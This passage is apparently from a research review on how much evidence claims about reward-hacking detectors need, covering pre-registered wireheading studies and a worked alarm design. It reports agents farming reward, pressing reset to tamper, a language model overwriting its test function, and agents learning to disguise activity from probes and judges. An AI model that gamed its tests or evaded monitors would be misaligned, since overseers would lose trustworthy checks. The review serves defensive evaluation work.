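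The work had five rounds, the first of them exploratory. Metoyer wrote the second round's predictions before its test runs but did not hash them. Rounds 3 to 5 had hashed plans, but Metoyer recorded the lock times himself and kept them out of version control. Readers can check that the released plans match the hashes in the paper, but not that the plans existed before training.

Round 2 used 10 seeds per condition, and later rounds used 20. Rounds 3 and 4 used new seeds, but round 5 reused round 4's seeds for the key-and-door task. It also took some of round 4's results as its comparison group, so Metoyer already knew the results for one side of those comparisons when he predicted the outcome. The second task used its own seeds.

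The paper lists 94 registered predictions and tests, of which 60 held, 32 failed and 2 could not be decided. Many of these overlap. For example, five of the failures are based on the same outcome. Metoyer therefore also grouped them into 23 hypotheses, and the results did not support 9 of those.

Several failures changed the explanation of the main result:

- **A formula for temptation.** Metoyer predicted how often agents would "farm" reward, for example by dropping and picking up the key repeatedly. In one condition he expected at most 2 farmers in 10 and found 7. In another he expected 2 to 8 and found none.
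- **A learning trap.** If agents farm because they discover farming before the goal, starting them near the goal should help. Farming appeared on 10 of 20 seeds with this change and 9 of 20 without it.
- **A price on tampering.** With a cost of 0.1 per reset, Metoyer expected about 3 of 20 agents to learn the task. All 20 did.
- **Losing a learned skill.** He expected at least 20% of the agents that reached the goal and later failed to have partly learned the task first. Only 7 of 77 had, so most of them had never learned it.

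After seeing the results, Metoyer could have fitted a new temptation formula to all the farming counts, or offered a plausible explanation in which agents learn a task and then abandon it.

Pre-registration did not correct poor measures, though. One rule labelled an agent a farmer if it repeated a rewarded event more than five times per episode. It labelled all ten agents in a control condition as farmers, although repeats earned them nothing. The rule was detecting long episodes, so it had the same fault as a detector that fires on its negative control. A similar rule counted agents as tamperers if they pressed reset at least once per episode. All 80 qualified, as predicted, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴, but this was little evidence of tampering because an agent acting at random would press reset about 91 times in a full-length episode.

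### Does a reward found by search resist tampering?

A second study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), used a program to search for the extra reward. Each candidate consisted of 12 numbers that set how strongly four kinds of event counted, how far each event relieved a need and how fast the need returned. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidates on two tasks. The study then tested the best three from each search on fresh seeds and chose the highest scorer as that method's winner. The search and this second test took 1,560 runs, and the final tests took 340, with no seed used in more than one role.

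The table follows the two winners through these stages. The score is the average success rate during training on the two search tasks.

| Stage | Seeds per task | Evolutionary winner | Random-search winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Second test | 10 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Final test | 20 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Evolutionary search's lead disappeared on new seeds, although the search scores alone would have supported a claim that it had found a clearly better reward. Picking the highest of many noisy scores probably explains much of the drop, but Metoyer notes that the seeds also differed between stages.

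In the final tests, 8 of 10 registered predictions held. On a task not used in the search, the evolutionary winner beat the plain task reward, a standard novelty bonus and the random-search winner. On the two search tasks, it beat the plain reward and the novelty bonus, but the predictions that it would also beat the random-search winner failed. In one of these failed comparisons, the average difference was 0.055, above the registered minimum of 0.05, but the p-value was 0.19, so Metoyer followed the rule fixed in advance and counted the prediction as failed.

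The paper also reports an unfavourable comparison that was not a registered test. The hand-designed reward from the earlier study, with events tailored to the new task, solved that task on all 20 seeds, while the evolutionary winner solved it on 4.

The plan for the tampering test based its prediction on the reward's own numbers. Learning should collapse if a reset at the start of an episode would yield a positive amount. The amount was 0.64, and the score fell from 0.83 without the reset action to 0.14 with it. The prediction succeeded for this one reward, but Metoyer would also have needed to test rewards with a negative amount to show that it can distinguish vulnerable rewards from safe ones.

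The second study repeated a measurement mistake from the first. It called agents "wireheading-like" partly because they pressed reset more than once per episode. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from random actions. Metoyer says the threshold was too low and relies on the fall in the score instead.

The date of this plan is much easier to check. Metoyer saved the protocol at 14:28:30 UTC on 28 October 2026 and uploaded it to GitHub, a public code-hosting site, 58 seconds later, before running any searches. An appendix lists every registered rule with its outcome. Another lists 18 changes and when each became public. Five come from an earlier calibration stage, which had its own plan, and 13 came after this protocol. Sixteen concern matters such as budgets and crashed connections. The other two add analyses, and Metoyer labelled one exploratory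 because he already knew the search results when he wrote it.

As in Smolyanskiy and Shock's study, the same seed did not always give the same run. In a check of 64 repeats, AMD processors all gave one result and Intel processors another. Metoyer therefore did not treat runs with the same seed as matched pairs. The difference also affects rules for crashed runs, because restarting a seed on another type of processor can amount to drawing a new random sample. Metoyer restarted 50 interrupted jobs with the same inputs, but did not recompute any saved results.

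### How the four registrations compare

| Study | Date of the plan | Changes to the plan | Seeds per condition | Reporting of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Order of events described, without an outside date in that account | Three versions, with reasons | 5, or 3 in the continuation | Both failed checks and the mixed verdict |
| Li and colleagues | Dated log in version control, with no outside date described | A second version of one comparison | 1 to 3 | Three missed runs, the continuation and the pilot |
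| Metoyer, *Satisfied, Not Solving* | Hashes with self-reported times | Separate amendments and 13 listed corrections | 10, then 20 | All 94 predictions and tests |
| Metoyer, *Found by Search* | Public upload dated by GitHub | 18 listed changes with public times | 20 in the final tests | Every registered rule |

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* is the most relevant of these studies to detectors because it predicts the outcomes of individual runs. However, it has the fewest seeds per condition, and its description of the log gives no date from an outside source. *Found by Search* has the most checkable date because of its public upload. A detector study could combine run-level predictions with a public upload and separate seeds, as in *Found by Search*, with little extra work beyond the additional runs.

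These four studies can't show that registration improves reinforcement learning research in general. Their authors chose to register and then published the failures, so the studies may not be typical. Any registered studies that went unpublished after a disappointing result are missing. Two of the four share an author, a learning algorithm and a family of grid worlds. Nobody repeated the same experiments without a plan, so there is no comparison group. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow every registration to its outcome and compare the results with similar unregistered work.

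## What would a sufficient study look like, and what if runs are too costly?

No recognised standards body or conference appears to have said what evidence a claim about a reinforcement learning detector needs. The nearest official guidance concerns tests of what language models can do. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a draft about benchmarks and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers automated tests of capabilities but leaves out agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, all of which matter in a detector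 study. OpenAI has released its tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's written reasoning, partly to help standardise such measurements, but they come from a single company.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the general advice to use at least ten seeds per configuration, or 30 if the effect is small, but ten healthy runs without an alarm are still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 26%. Because there is no standard, the requirements below are a proposal based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

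### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence a study needs depends on how much its authors want to claim. Each row of the table adds to the requirements of the row above it.

| Claim | Runs and controls | Inspection and registration | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score differs between two groups of runs | Five runs per group from one configuration; whole pipeline refitted on shuffled labels | Check every run's label; report every signal tried | The difference disappears or reverses in further runs |
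| The detector separates new runs of the same configuration | Frozen detector and fresh seeds; 20 runs with the property and 29 without | Read all errors and a random sample of the other cases; register the threshold and failure rule | More misses or false alarms than the rule allows |
| It does so for the stated reason | 29 runs for each control that keeps a suspected confound and removes the property; a simple rule based on that confound | Read what set off each alarm; register a limit for every control | Too many alarms on a control, or a simple rule that does equally well |
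| It is fit to trigger an action | 29 pairs of runs, with and without the action, in the setting where people will use it | Read what agents do once the action is possible; register the cost of errors and the smallest worthwhile benefit | Too little benefit, or agents that learn to avoid the alarm |

Five runs per group are enough to support a difference, but a result that isn't significant leaves the question open.

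The larger numbers come from the earlier formula for silent runs, by which 29 silent runs support a false alarm rate below 10% and 59 support one below 5%. If the detector catches 18 of 20 runs with the property, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the lower end of the ordinary two-sided 95% interval is about 68%. The one-sided lower bound, calculated on the same basis as the false alarm limits, is about 72%.

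A study can rule out only the confounds it tests for, so it should name them when it claims to explain why a detector succeeds.

### A worked design for a reward-hacking alarm

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained most of the kinds of runs such a study needs. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. The model earned reward when its program passed a set of tests, but it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran them. Wong and colleagues trained the model with ten seeds with this loophole open and ten with it removed. They wanted to prevent hacking, but a team could use the same environment to validate a detector.

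Suppose the team's detector is a second language model that judges every answer. The detector flags a run when the share of flagged answers over 20 consecutive training steps exceeds a threshold. A separate threshold for the run is necessary because a judge with a 5% false alarm rate per answer would flag about 5,000 answers in a run without hacking that produces 256 answers at each of 400 steps.

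| Part | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | In this configuration, the alarm fires on at least 70% of hacking runs and fewer than 5% of honest runs, and it doesn't merely respond to high reward |
| Label | In a hacking run, answers that overwrite the tests outnumber correct answers by step 400 |
| Calibration runs | Seeds 1 to 10, each trained once with the loophole open and once with it removed |
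| Hacking runs | Loophole open, seeds 101 upwards, until there are 20 hacking runs or 40 runs in total |
| Matched honest runs | Loophole removed, seeds 101 to 159 |
| High-reward honest runs | Loophole removed, easier problems, seeds 201 to 229 |
| Threshold | Halfway between the highest honest run and the lowest hacking run in calibration |
| Failure | Fewer than 18 alarms on the 20 hacking runs, or any alarm on the 59 matched or 29 high-reward runs |
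| Undecided | Fewer than 20 hacking runs after 40 attempts |

The design takes up to 148 runs. If the team accepted a 10% limit on false alarms, it could stop at 29 matched honest runs and save 30.

Before training, the team has to check that removing the loophole changes nothing else. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) recommends checking that a simulation with a feature switched off exactly matches a saved baseline. The team could score the same 1,000 saved answers, all of which don't tamper with the tests, in both versions of the environment. Each answer should earn the same reward in both.

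The label needs checking too, because an open loophole doesn't guarantee hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* paired verifiers that had known exploits with a secure one. Its Qwen models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The study measured hacking by the gap between the two verifiers' rewards, but many apparent hacks were honest attempts at a program, with bugs that the weaker tests had missed. In the hypothetical study, people who can't see the alarms should therefore check a sample of answers from every run. Runs where the model doesn't hack despite the open loophole are valuable extra controls, and the team should report alarms on them separately.

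The team then freezes the plan and the code. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) hashed a plan with numerical pass and fail limits before opening the seeds, and first ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls. Running the controls first can catch a bug that the team can then fix before seeing the results. Naming the seeds also lets a team set some aside for later. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of language-model pretraining, named three replication seeds before training them and reports that the results have not yet been looked at.

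The threshold in the table lies halfway between the honest and hacking calibration runs to reduce the chance that a new honest run exceeds it. If the team placed it at the highest of the ten honest calibration runs, there would be only a 14% chance that all 59 new honest runs stayed below it, because the highest of all 69 would have to be among the first ten. If the honest and hacking calibration runs overlap, there is no gap to put the threshold in, and the detector isn't ready for a test.

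High reward is the most obvious confound. A model that overwrites the tests can pass nearly every problem, so its reward rises sharply. The design includes honest agents trained on easier problems because they also earn more reward. The judge also has to outperform a simpler rule, a threshold on reward alone that the team sets on the same calibration runs, just as the robot monitor has to outperform its timer.

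This test is hard to pass, even for a good detector. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% would catch at least 18 of 20 hacking runs 92% of the time. But even with a false alarm rate of only 1%, it would raise no false alarms across all 59 matched runs just 55% of the time. The team could make the test fairer by planning 93 matched runs and allowing one false alarm. Passing would still support a 5% limit on the false alarm rate, and the same detector would stay within the one-alarm allowance 76% of the time. With a 10% limit and one false alarm allowed, the team would need 46 matched runs, and the detector would stay within the allowance 92% of the time.

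### When an alarm leads to action

Passing this test would not be enough to justify acting on the alarm. The team would first have to specify the action. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes one example, in which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless its staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A test of such an alarm would have to measure how often staff reach the right verdict in that time and how much harm each needless halt does.

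If the alarm affects the agent's reward, a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Wong and colleagues penalised answers flagged by a judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity). In most runs, the agent still learned to hack. They also simulated monitors that made random errors, with 70% and 90% accuracy. These did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. An agent can learn to exploit a real monitor's errors because, unlike random ones, they follow a pattern.

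Reusing seeds can hide the fact that agents learn to disguise their internal activity from a probe. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to answers from three earlier hacking runs, then used it as a penalty in new training. Agents trained on the same three seeds did not learn to disguise their activity, but agents trained on seven other seeds did. The probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.32 lower on the trained agents' activity than on the original model's. The probe still suppressed hacking on the new seeds, so the hacking rate alone would not have revealed the change.

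A second detector might also miss the evasion. In three runs trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%, although the intervals are wide.

An alarm intended to prevent hacking therefore needs a test with its action switched on. If no hacking occurs in 29 such runs, the remaining hacking rate is probably below 10%, and the paired runs without the action show whether there was any hacking to prevent. The team also has to measure how well the agents do the task, because an agent that doesn't hack the tests can still be useless. Under the heaviest of the penalties that grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

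### The objection that runs cost too much

For large language models, even the smaller versions of this design may be impractical. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *AdaStop* that researchers can't repeat a training run many times when it lasts weeks or months. Even in cheaper research on simulated robot tasks, they found that 11 of 18 papers at a major 2022 machine-learning conference used only three to five runs.

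Cost is a weaker objection for small models. Wong and colleagues repeated every experiment with ten seeds, for a total of well over 150 runs, though they could not afford to extend every run. Companies also accept large costs for monitoring itself. OpenAI puts the compute cost of its new safety monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

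For the largest models, the cost of runs is a good reason to do a smaller study, but a smaller study can't support the same claim. Three runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 63%, however expensive the runs were. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether evaluations that use less computing count as good practice. Several methods can reduce the cost, but each involves a trade-off.

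**Paired seeds** can make a comparison between two conditions much more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared simulated economies with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The basic income changed wealth inequality by −0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. Comparing the runs in pairs gave a 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018.

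Pairing helps when a seed affects both conditions in the same way. If the two results have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, *r* paired runs are as informative as *r*/(1 − ρ) independent ones. Pairing therefore gains nothing when ρ is zero and loses precision when ρ is negative. Sharma found high correlations in one economic simulator, but language-model runs may diverge as soon as one of them finds an exploit. Pairing also doesn't lower the upper limit on the false alarm rate. If the detector raises no alarms on 22 healthy runs, its false alarm rate could still be 13%, whether or not those runs are paired.

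**Smaller models** make the full design affordable, but their results may not apply to the large model. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. If two models of similar size can differ this much, a result on a small model is weak evidence about a much larger one. Small models are still useful for finding faults in the detector and the test before paying for a large run.

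**Sequential stopping** means training in batches and stopping once the answer is clear. With AdaStop, Mathieu and colleagues compared algorithms for simulated robots in batches of five runs, up to 30. One comparison needed only five runs per algorithm, while another used all 30 without finding a difference. The stopping rule must account for checking the data repeatedly.

In the worked design, sequential stopping saves runs mainly when the detector is bad. The team can stop at the first alarm on an honest run, because one such alarm is enough to fail the detector. A detector that fires on 20% of honest runs would raise its first alarm after five runs on average. A good detector still has to be tested on all 59 runs. Stopping early also makes the estimate of the error rate less precise.

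**Shared archives** can replace some new runs. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) contains over 25,000 tracked runs with their training metrics and exact settings, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* came with 100 runs per game for each of six algorithms. Such collections could provide a first estimate of the false alarm rate for a detector that uses ordinary training logs. A detector that uses internal activity needs saved networks, which *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) provides along with full training records.

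Archived runs are not fresh, and their labels may be too unreliable for a strict limit. The MALT dataset has 10,919 transcripts, but they come from only 21 models. METR (2025) reviewed 1,014 benign transcripts by hand and presumed that another 8,229 were benign, with an expected label error of 6%, or about 500 transcripts. A perfect detector would flag those 500 and appear to have a false alarm rate of 6% on the unreviewed transcripts, so they can't support a claimed limit of 5% until someone reads the flagged transcripts.

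### Measuring seed noise before crediting a gain

Researchers can also search with single runs and save repeated runs for the best candidates. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes a workflow of this kind, in which a language model adjusts the training settings for networks that steer simulated spacecraft. The networks learn by imitating an optimal controller rather than by reinforcement learning, but lucky seeds are a problem there too.

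1. Train the baseline settings with ten seeds, and calculate the mean score and its standard deviation, σ.
2. Search for better settings, using one run for each.
3. Train the leading candidates again on ten fresh seeds.
4. Accept an improvement only if the new mean beats the baseline by at least 2σ and every fresh run meets the safety requirements.

In one task, a spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone, and lower scores were better. The baseline averaged 8.45 with a σ of 1.55, so an improvement had to be at least 3.1 to meet the 2σ requirement. The best single run in the search scored 0.33, but on fresh seeds its settings averaged 0.61 and varied widely. A candidate with a wider network averaged 0.38, varied much less and met the safety requirements on all ten seeds, so Jain and Linares chose it instead. Both candidates far exceeded the 2σ requirement, and the fresh seeds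 showed which was more reliable. Re-running the leading candidates also changed the choice on a second task.

Estimating the noise, σ, also takes enough seeds. A change to the learning rate seemed to matter when Jain and Linares estimated σ from fewer than ten seeds, but not once they used ten. Even with ten, if the scores follow a bell curve, the true σ could be about 1.8 times the estimate.

A detector team could follow the same steps by measuring how much a baseline detector's performance varies across groups of runs, searching for better detectors on calibration runs, and testing the best two or three on fresh seeds. This saves a lot of training, but the team never retests a good detector that scored poorly by chance in the search. The team also uses the fresh seeds to choose between the finalists, so it needs another set for the winner's final test. Jain and Linares did not run that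 final test. They also ran only one search per task, so they can't say how often the workflow would find equally good settings.

### Claiming less

When none of these savings is enough, researchers can limit their claim to what their runs support. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that help check X-ray reports. It planned a replication on three new runs, with a limit on any increase in false alarms. Its intervals describe how results vary between patients for those three models, but not how a fourth training run would turn out.

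Wong and colleagues also described their results more cautiously in a later version. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they reported that improved monitors cut hacking rates from 70–100% to 0%. In the November 2026 version, they reported that some interventions reduced hacking to its level before training. In one experiment in that version, the improved probe lowered the hacking rate by only about 9 percentage points.

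A company about to release one large model may only need a claim about that model. It can test the detector on many separate tasks done by the model, without training another. If the detector raises no alarms on 299 randomly chosen clean trajectories, the company can claim a false alarm rate below 1% for this model on tasks of this kind. It also needs enough confirmed hacks by the same model to estimate the detection rate, and these may be hard to find. The company would have to repeat the test for its next model, even if both were trained with the same recipe.
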